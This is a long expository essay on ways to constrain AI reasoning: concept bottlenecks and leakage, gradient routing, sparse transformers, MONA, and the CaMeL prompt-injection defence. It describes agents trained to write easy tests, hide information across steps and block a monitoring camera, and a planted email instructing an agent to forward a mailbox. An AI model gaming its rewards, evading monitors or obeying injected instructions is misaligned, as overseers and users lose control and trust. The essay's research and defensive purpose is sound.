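Critics of this turn object to judging research by short-term results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has to do the extra work of looking inside a model and still compete with methods that don't, so the work that survives is whatever wins, even if it explains nothing. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and regretted that AI safety researchers had largely given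 up on understanding intelligence itself, which is Mayer's goal. Someone else replied that most progress comes from small steps, and that such steps could reduce the risk a great deal.

These critics have a point about basic research, but that doesn't settle how much to spend on any one kind. Researchers who compare methods only on steering and detection will miss a theory that becomes useful ten years later. But it is hard to tell such a theory from one that will never be useful, and this is as true of Mayer's theory of intelligence as of theories about circuits.

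Two defences of detailed reverse engineering don't depend on it outperforming simpler methods today. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an April 2025 essay for much more interpretability research and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Results so far can't refute a forecast for 2030 to 2035. Sharkey and colleagues argue in their survey of open problems that networks don't naturally divide into the components their designers gave them, such as layers or neurons. Even people who take a structural approach therefore have to find the parts that matter, but they don't necessarily have to decode the rest of the network.

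By 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen's labels had strengthened the evidence for steering with autoencoders, but prompting still did better. Anthropic researchers helped build AuditBench, in which prompting tools did best, while others at the company continued to study models' internals through the J-space. Other researchers are trying to make networks easier to decode by training them with far fewer connections.

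### When there are no examples to learn from

Marks defends interpretability without expecting a complete account of a network. He thinks that if the field is ever going to be useful, vague, approximate knowledge should already be useful. He sees its main value when people know what they want to change but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it expects them to believe. If the two agree in all the available examples, a probe trained on those examples can't distinguish the two, and more training on the same examples may not help either.

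Marks and his colleagues had tested this idea on a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. In its training data, profession and gender went together, so the classifier could rely on gender. The researchers looked at the features it used and removed those related to gender. They didn't need examples that separated gender from profession, which a probe or a steering vector for gender would normally require. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also did well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks accepts this but still thinks the method could work where no list of words would. One person who replied to him doubted that such cases would be common in practice, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better examples.

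Detailed reverse engineering has had other, narrow successes. Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2024 that autoencoders were among the best ways to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, while leaving its other abilities largely intact. The success most relevant to Mayer is the Sokoban researchers' change to particular weights, because it affected how far a network plans.

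None of the comparisons with prompting and probes included an intervention on cognitive architecture, such as a limit on planning or on the use of concepts. They tested whether a model could be made to mention a bridge, whether a classifier could spot a harmful request, and whether an investigator could guess a secret. The results show that steering and detection often don't require full decoding. They can't show that such a limit would work, because a prompt or a vector doesn't impose one.

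A fair test would compare several ways of shortening a model's plans. Researchers could tell the model to look no more than two steps ahead, train it on examples of short plans, or weaken the connections that extend a plan. They would then measure how far ahead it still plans and how much other ability it has lost. Prompting might well do best again with a cooperative model, since developers train models to follow instructions. Mayer wants the limit for a system whose goals may be wrong, so the test would also need models with a reason to ignore the instruction.

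## Networks trained with a prescribed internal structure

The experiments described so far started from trained networks, so researchers had to search them for parts such as Holtman's list of actions. Developers can also set some of a network's internal structure during training. They can choose which concepts its decisions pass through, where it stores certain knowledge, how many connections it has, or how far into the future its rewards extend.

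### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes a prediction in two stages. An encoder takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and scores it on a list of concepts that people chose, such as "black wings". A classifier then predicts the species from these scores alone. Training requires examples labeled with both the concepts and the species. One widely used collection of bird photographs has labels for 112 attributes and 200 species.

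Developers can train the two stages separately, with the classifier learning from the true concepts, or train the encoder first and then the classifier on the encoder's predictions. They can also train both at once by minimizing λ × (error on concepts) + (error on the task), where λ sets how much concept errors count relative to task errors.

A person can change a concept score and see how the model's decision changes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. These models are meant to let people intervene on every concept without searching for an alignment map. This works only if each score contains information about the concept it is named for and nothing else.

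### Information in the decimals

Suppose a clinic refers every patient who has a fever or a rash. A bottleneck model scores both concepts between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means that the patient has the symptom. Joint training might produce these invented fever scores:

| Patient | Fever score | Model's decision | Decision after a nurse enters the true fever value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
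| Neither symptom | 0.02 | Don't refer | Don't refer |
| Rash only | 0.08 | Refer | Don't refer |
| Fever only | 0.95 | Refer | Refer |
| Both | 0.95 | Refer | Refer |

The classifier can get every decision right by referring anyone whose fever score is above 0.05. If the rash scores are also accurate, every concept is correct when rounded, so the model passes ordinary tests. For the second patient, it displays "no fever, rash, refer", which looks like a sensible explanation even though the classifier never uses the rash score. The classifier gets its information about the rash from the difference between fever scores of 0.02 and 0.08.

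When a nurse correctly replaces 0.08 with 0, the model wrongly stops referring the patient. If someone sets the rash score to zero for everybody to keep rashes from influencing referrals, nothing changes. The second failure is more serious for a safety constraint, because the developer would believe the model could no longer use the concept.

Researchers call this problem leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on a task of the same form, with two yes-or-no concepts joined by "or". When λ was low, the scores for the first concept strongly predicted both the answer and the second concept. For concept i, they measure how much more its score reveals about the answer than its true value would:

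CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y)).

Here ĉ_i is the score, c_i is the true value and y is the correct answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, knowing whether a patient really has a fever removes 38% of the uncertainty about the referral. The fever score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A second measure applies the same idea to pairs of concepts.

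Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both had perfect accuracy, to three decimal places, on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers replaced every score with the true concept, one model did as well as a classifier trained on true concepts from the start, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. Across eight datasets, their measure correlated with this kind of loss of accuracy at between 0.49 and 0.84.

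Other definitions can give different results. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well simple classifiers predict the answer from the learned concepts and from the true ones. This comparison would detect the clinic's problem, because the fever score alone predicts referrals better than fever itself does. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures what the exact scores reveal about the answer beyond what the rounded ones do. This measure would be zero for the clinic's two concepts taken together, because fever and rash already determine the answer, even though the classifier gets it from the decimals.

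A low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the decision, either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM scored 0.0017 on Parisini and colleagues' leakage measure, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck. ECBM's score was low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 and train the classifier separately on true concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. A model with unrounded scores was still highly accurate, which was only possible through leakage. With rounding, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should have. Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty. To keep some of it, the same paper makes several predictions with random parts of the encoder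 switched off, rounds each one, and averages the results.

Raising λ also reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage never falls to zero. When λ was above about 10, their models often learned the task badly or began to leak more.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. People rarely think of every relevant concept in advance, and a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless it can get that information another way. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes to allow leakage but also train the model to be accurate when someone supplies the true concepts. That would fix the nurse's problem, but it doesn't guarantee that blocking a concept stops the model from using it, which an architecture-level constraint on concepts would need.

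### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Listing the relevant concepts is harder for a language model than for a bird classifier. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), one earlier text classifier had to query GPT-4 several times for each text, which limited it to 250 samples. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe how software from the AI company Guide Labs labelled over a trillion tokens with more than 33,000 concepts. They used these labels to train Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that writes by filling in masked words.

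The last transformer layer produces a vector h for each position in the text. Steerling splits this vector into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The known part, k, is a sum of learned vectors for the named concepts, each multiplied by its score. The unknown part, u, is the same kind of sum over about three times as many concepts, which the model learns on its own. The remainder, ε, is whatever these two leave out. Since the output layer is linear, one can calculate exactly how much each part contributes to the score of every possible next word.

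The remainder makes this a much weaker constraint than the one on the bird classifier. By definition, the three parts add up to the original vector, so no information has to pass through a named concept when the model runs. Training only discourages the model from relying on the remainder, by randomly dropping some of it. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because a version without it was much less capable.

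They report that the known and unknown parts together account for 87.6% of the contributions to the model's output. The unknown concepts included in that figure have no names, so Byrnes's problem of unlabelled entities applies to them. Training penalizes only linear overlap between the known and unknown parts.

To prevent leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels during part of training, so that the output layer couldn't depend on information hidden in the scores' decimals. They did this at every step at first and about half the time later. They stopped in the final phase because the model doesn't have the correct labels when it is in use. None of their four measures of interpretability tests whether a concept's score contains information beyond the concept it is named for.

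The evidence on how much the concept module hurts performance is encouraging but indirect. Steerling's developers trained smaller models with and without the module, across a thousandfold range of computing power, and concluded that the penalty is small and stays fixed as models grow. But the module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights and 4% of Steerling, so the smallest models with the module were unusually handicapped, which complicates the comparison.

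On seven standard tests, Steerling averaged 51.6%, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and learned from different data, so the averages can't show how much of the difference is due to the module.

After the main training run on 1.2 trillion tokens, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer Steerling by adding a concept's own vector to its activations. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they added the vector. Steering scored 1.020 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the concept's presence with the text's quality, while prompting for the concept scored 1.156. The model had never encountered such a change in training. They then used part of another 150 billion tokens of training to add concept vectors and reward the model for responding, which raised the steering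 score to 1.148.

So the developers couldn't reliably intervene on a concept, even one with a built-in vector, until they trained the model to respond to it. The module also comes after all the transformer's layers, so any planning has already happened by the time the module divides up the result. Limiting concepts there would restrict what the model writes more directly than how it reasons.

### Giving knowledge a place

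Byrnes doubted that developers could confine everything an AI knows about people to one module. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues tried to control where a network learns things.

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing puts a mask on these changes that depends on the example. If a text is about viruses, for instance, the mask can let one chosen group of units learn from it and block the others. For an activation z and a mask m between 0 and 1, developers can do this by replacing z with

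m·z + (1 − m)·stop(z),

where stop(z) has the same value as z but passes no learning signal back. The sum is always z, so the network's answer to this example doesn't change. With m = 0, the weights that produced z learn nothing from the example through that activation, and with m = 1 they learn as usual. After training, the developers delete the chosen units and hope that the knowledge goes with them.

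In a small demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the compressed code and 5 to 9 to the other. A new decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4. In their largest model, a language model with about 0.7 billion weights, they routed a few words related to virology to a small set of units and then removed those units. The model became much worse at predicting virology texts and only slightly worse at predicting ordinary ones.

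Developers can't label every sentence about a subject, but the method may not require it. Once the chosen units have learned about viruses from labelled text, they also help predict unlabelled text about viruses. That leaves less error for other units to correct, so training is less likely to teach them the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, and it partly answers Byrnes.

Knowledge of virology is easier to remove than knowledge of people, though. Most text was written by people, about people or for people, so removing everything a model knows about them would probably ruin the model. The deletion also removes knowledge without changing how the model reasons. Gradient routing might still help constrain reasoning if developers could label examples that require long plans and route them to units they could later remove. Cloud and colleagues did something loosely similar with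 an agent in a simple grid world, training separate modules for wanted and unwanted behaviour.

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, counts gradient routing among its inspirations. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a model that learns from maths solutions written in pirate speech, when its developers want it to learn only the maths. If they simply remove the "pirate" direction from each update, the model learns to represent pirate speech another way, because using it still reduces the error. Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted behaviour in a place where developers can delete it, so training doesn't push the model to find a workaround.

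### Fewer connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made networks easier to decode without deciding in advance what any part should do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, and in the sparsest models only about one in a thousand remained. With so few connections per neuron, it is harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

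The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other unit stayed fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit for a task severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

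The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that distinction to the end of the string. The researchers picked this circuit and two others because they looked simple, and interpreting each by hand took a researcher about a day.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. In a simplified version, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list appears shallower than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would therefore cause errors, and they did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar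 ability, which suggests that the explanation applies to some extent beyond the original network.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both its ability and its interpretability, but doesn't remove the inefficiency.

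They also tried to use a sparse model as a guide to an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate activations from one to the other. When they changed the sparse model's record of which kind of quotation mark had been opened and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other kind. A similar edit to control whether a line ends in a colon had a weaker effect. One proposal is to build a sparse guide for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, instead of trying to explain a whole model.

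*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. This is still reverse engineering, because sparse training limits how many connections a network has but doesn't require it to have a planner or a separate list of options. Someone who wants to limit the network's planning first has to find it.

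### Rewarding one step at a time

None of these methods limits planning directly. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") comes closer, although it changes what a network learns to achieve rather than prescribing its internal structure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it at Google DeepMind to stop agents from learning harmful multi-step strategies.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later, which can be dangerous. Suppose the server program from earlier earns one point for each gigabyte it frees, the backups take up 100 gigabytes, and a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay. Moving the backups to the temporary folder frees nothing, but a restart at the next step deletes them and frees 100 gigabytes, so the move gets credit for 90 points. Safely copying the backups gets only 81, because the program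 needs an extra step to check the copy before it deletes the originals. Training therefore favours the move that destroys the backups.

With MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for the approval of an overseer, who judges whether the action seems a good step for the future. Neither moving the backups nor copying them frees anything immediately. If the overseer gives 10 points for copying and none for moving files to a folder that the next restart will empty, training favours copying. The overseer doesn't have to work out the harmful plan, as long as its first step has no obvious merit.

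The program could still take a single harmful step. Deleting the backups at once earns 100 points immediately, so the overseer would have to subtract more than 90 to make copying the better choice. Approval must also come from the overseer's own judgement about the future. If the overseer waited to see how much space the program eventually freed and rewarded the earlier steps accordingly, the program would again be rewarded for long-term results.

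Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training rewards it for passing its own tests, so it learns to write tests that are too easy. In the second, a model handles loan applications in two steps, and ordinary training can teach it to hide information in the first step for use in the second. In the third, an agent in a grid world pushes boxes while a camera monitors it, and ordinary training teaches it to block the camera. MONA prevented these strategies without anyone having to detect them. The language model tasks had only two steps, and the longer tasks were all in grid worlds, so the experiments don't show how well MONA works when a language model takes a long series of actions.

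MONA is nevertheless the tested method closest to a limit on planning. It shortens the period over which consequences can shape what the agent learns, and nobody has to decode the agent to use it. It also stops an agent from learning foresight from later results. A cap on search depth does not prevent this, since the chess program that searched only one move ahead still learned foresight from later results.

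A network trained with MONA may still contain a planner. A language model may have learned to plan before MONA training starts, and a far-sighted overseer may approve of steps that require thinking ahead. The theorem on agents with immediate goals doesn't rule out a world model either. MONA removes a reason to develop certain plans, whereas Mayer wants a system that can't form them even if it has a reason to.

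How much ability an agent loses under MONA depends on the overseer. The agent can't learn an excellent strategy if its first step looks pointless to the overseer, even though ordinary training might have found that strategy by trial and error. The loss could be small for tasks where people recognise good steps when they see them.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave a general reason to expect that systems with designed structure will eventually be outperformed. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but as computers became cheaper, "general methods that leverage computation" overtook these programs. He concluded that researchers should build in ways of discovering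 things and leave out what people have already discovered.

Weight-sparse transformers fit his argument well, because a developer with a fixed budget could train a far more capable ordinary model. Steerling's remainder fits it too, since Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model did so much worse when everything had to pass through concepts. In response to the wider worry, they say that the disadvantage of using the concept module doesn't grow with scale. This is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from comparisons of small models, and the largest model they have tried the module on has 8 billion weights.

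The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that successful systems still contain a great deal of human design. Image networks succeeded partly because people built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Transformers also have an architecture that people designed. Structure can therefore remain in use as computation grows if it helps a network learn, but this gives little reason to expect the same of structure meant to prevent something.

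Goodfire replies that its methods put more computation into training and don't hard-code human rules. It wants to choose what a model learns from each example, but not how the model represents it. This is also a fair defence of gradient routing and MONA, which need no list of concepts and let the network learn its own solutions. However, Goodfire says its current techniques mostly shape relatively simple behaviours, and it has a commercial interest in the approach.

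Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. Mayer plans to write only these two by hand, which follows Sutton's advice more closely than a list of 33,000 concepts does. But a cap on planning conflicts with that advice because it stops the search from using extra computation. Developers who impose a cap will fall behind those who don't on any task that rewards longer plans. Mayer can accept that disadvantage if his system has to do only one task, as long as the capped system can do that task well enough.

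## Systems assembled from separate modelling, planning and acting parts

Developers can also leave a network as it is and put the structure in ordinary software around it. One program stores memories, another prompts a language model for a plan, and a third carries the plan out. Because people wrote these parts, nobody has to search for them or find an alignment map.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a language agent, a language model that software connects to the outside world, in terms of its memory, action space and decision procedure. Working memory holds the current task, and long-term memory holds facts, past events and procedures. The action space includes external actions, such as sending a message, and internal ones, such as retrieving a memory. The decision procedure is a loop that proposes actions, evaluates them and carries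 one out. The scheme comes from older programs such as Soar, which chose actions by matching rules against its working memory. The language model inside an agent is opaque, unlike Soar's rules, which people could understand.

### One request through CaMeL

The clearest tested example is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It defends against prompt injection, in which a language model obeys an instruction that a stranger wrote into text it reads, such as an email. This can happen because the model receives its user's request and any emails or web pages as a single stream of text.

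CaMeL builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. A privileged model makes the plan without seeing the emails, while a quarantined model reads the emails but can't use any tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, follows one request through the system, in which the user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

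The privileged model receives the request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder to that address. The subject and text of the reminder are already in the program.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted because anyone could have written it. The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter labels the address untrusted too because it came from the email, and doesn't show it to the privileged model.

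Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, a rule that people wrote for that tool. Here, the policy requires a trusted recipient. If the address is already trusted in the user's settings, the system sends the reminder. Otherwise, it can ask the user for approval.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, CaMeL won't forward anything, because the program has no forwarding step. But the instruction could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. Willison's original design didn't protect against this, so Debenedetti and colleagues added the labels and policies.

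Labels can also record who may read something. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that data derived from two documents may go only to people who may read both. If Ana, Bob and Carla can read one report, and Bob, Carla and Dev can read another, a summary of the two may go only to Bob and Carla.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated workspace, messaging, banking and travel settings. Testers can plant instructions in the data an agent reads.

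CaMeL stops almost all of these attacks but completes fewer tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the original completion rate as 67%. According to Kolluri and colleagues, defences of this type reduce task completion by up to 30% when there is no attack.

Two later tests had lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran CaMeL with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, also without attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the 48 failed tasks, the program didn't do what the user had asked. In most of the other 26, CaMeL's policies blocked legitimate requests.

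*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, an extended benchmark in which one agent hands out work to several others. Multi-CaMeL, the paper's own design, also controls what the agents can pass to each other. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
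| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the successful attacks were on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so this benchmark can't show that CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed for GPT-5.5 might still succeed.

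Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison exaggerates how much such defences limit agents. Real products often require the user to approve any action with consequences, and benchmarks don't count those interruptions. So they counted only the tasks that agents completed without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks this way. Fides, a design with similar labels from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), completed 50.1%. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, which gives the planning model information about the policies in advance, completed 59.1%. This comparison is fair for developers who would otherwise require approval each time, but less so for those who would let the agent act without it.

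### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity: the agent's tool calls can only follow a program based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but can't add one. For example, a program might tell Bob that a meeting is off if an email says so, and otherwise send a reminder. A false email could make the agent send the wrong message, but couldn't make it send a payment. The guarantee holds even if neither model can recognise a malicious instruction.

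The policies also protect the data in each call, if people have labelled the data and written the policies correctly. Writing and maintaining policies is a burden, and users who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the data is true. The quarantined model may misread a document, and its summary may mislead the user. CaMeL also assumes that the user's request and the privileged model are trustworthy. If the privileged model misunderstands the request, the interpreter will run the wrong program. Tallam and Miller add that information can leak indirectly, for example when the number of times a program repeats a harmless step depends on a private value.

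Some tasks don't suit the design. If the user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email, nobody can write the program without reading the email. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email, which makes its contents trusted. The user then makes one decision for a ten-item list instead of ten, but protection depends on the user's judgement rather than the design's guarantee. AgentDojo may have too few tasks of this kind. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more tasks that change as the agent works, GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with defences than without them.

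### Several agents, several requests and whole screens

CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent doesn't automatically apply to a group of agents. In the design that Peters-Gill and colleagues studied, each agent treats a message from the agent above it as its user's request. If the upper agent includes text from a web page in that message, the lower agent's planner reads the text as a trusted instruction. This explains every successful attack in the table's middle column. The researchers also proved that the problem affects any such system with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted data, as long as agents can include tool output in their messages.

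Multi-CaMeL separates instructions from data. An agent sends its instruction as text and puts anything it got from a tool in a separate set of variables. The next planner can refer to these variables by name but can't read them. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by only another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

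*SPA* (2026) extends labels across a series of requests from the same user. It also labels a step's result as untrusted if untrusted data determines whether the step runs, even if the step uses only trusted values.

The design is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete program without seeing the screen, including fallbacks for obstacles such as cookie banners. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

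The order of actions is still guaranteed, but policies are much less useful when the system acts by clicking on a screen. A developer can write a rule for a tool called "send email" because it has a definite meaning. But a click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer, and the system has to rely on a model's description of the screen to determine which.

### Scientist AI

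CaMeL's planner still pursues whatever goal it receives. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build systems that understand the world without pursuing goals in it. He and his colleagues proposed such a design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

One part of a Scientist AI would be a world model that proposes theories to explain observations. The other would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. In the earlier server example, such a system could estimate the probability that a restart would destroy the backups, but it wouldn't choose whether to restart.

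Bengio and his colleagues say a Scientist AI could help researchers make discoveries, act as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when they are too likely to cause harm, and support research on building more powerful AI safely.

One proposal for keeping goals from emerging is to make the training objective independent of what the system's answers do in the world. A system rewarded for predictions that come true could learn to make self-fulfilling ones, as a forecast of a bank run may cause one. If the objective ignores such effects, training does not reward the system for causing them. Another option is to ask only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

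These measures are meant to reduce the risk that a trained system has goals, but they don't prove that it has none. A learned world model might still contain a planner, as Hubinger and colleagues warned. People could also turn the system back into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. The 2025 work presents a design and a research agenda, so its safety claims rest on argument rather than measurements of a finished system.

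### Safeguarded AI and a small working relative

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, would keep a powerful AI but check what it proposes to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes the general design, which combines a world model, a safety specification that defines what must not happen, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof gives a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

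Suppose the specification for the server requires the probability of losing every copy of the backups to stay below 1 in 10,000. In this invented world model, copying fails once in 100 attempts, and a check misses one bad copy in 1,000. The verifier rejects a plan that copies the backups and immediately deletes the originals, because the probability of loss is 1 in 100. It accepts a plan that deletes the originals only after the copy passes a check, because the probability of making a bad copy and failing to detect it is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

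If the world model leaves out the risk of a fire that destroys both disks, the guarantee doesn't cover that risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore calls for a model that covers every effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, includes too much rather than too little. This makes the guarantee more dependable, but the verifier also rejects more safe plans.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that software can verify. It cites progress on separate pieces, such as learned models whose error researchers can measure, but presents combining them as a vision.

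CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, is a much smaller example of a working verifier. It translates the planner's program into a finite set of states and checks every possible path through them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the planner, which can revise the program.

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, whereas CaMeLoT's rules can cover a whole program. In a simulated security centre, the agent had to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, and resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opened. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe variants of a plan. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the result shows what CaMeLoT can check but not how often such violations occur.

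CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. Most of the others depend on facts that aren't available until the program runs, such as who currently has access to a file. CaMeLoT also treats loops cautiously, so it may block safe programs.

However, CaMeLoT can only prove facts about the program, whereas Safeguarded AI needs proofs about the world. For example, CaMeLoT can prove that every path through the program calls the function for resolving a ticket, but not that the intruder has left the network.

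### Deployed systems

Google uses a weaker form of separation in the Chrome browser. Google says the model that plans Chrome's actions is vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads web pages to decide what to do next. Google has added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check the planner's output. The critic is partly based on CaMeL and Willison's two-model design, and Google Cloud describes it as isolated. This design lets the planner react to what it finds on a page, but CaMeL's guarantee no longer applies because safety depends partly on the critic's judgement.

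Programming assistants often rely on a person instead. Kolluri and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code, which can read files on its own but asks the user to approve other tool calls. This is much like Holtman's filter on a list of actions, except that a person decides each time.

Many deployed models also write out their reasoning, which lets people read part of the process. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this written reasoning is less reliable for monitoring in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A CaMeL program is more reliable in one respect, because the interpreter carries out exactly the steps in it.

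### Reasoning inside the parts

The program is the output of the planner's reasoning, though, which happens in the privileged model's weights. A developer can easily limit CaMeL's programs to two steps, but this doesn't limit how many steps ahead the model plans when it writes one.

A planner with a harmful goal could also write a short program that looks ordinary and breaks no policy. The interpreter would run it because CaMeL assumes the planner is trustworthy. The policies would still limit the damage, which may be enough for a bank whose software refuses payments to unknown accounts. But Mayer wants to limit the system's reasoning, and the policies limit only its effects. Developers could combine CaMeL with MONA, which changes what a planner learns to pursue, but neither would show how the trained planner reasons.

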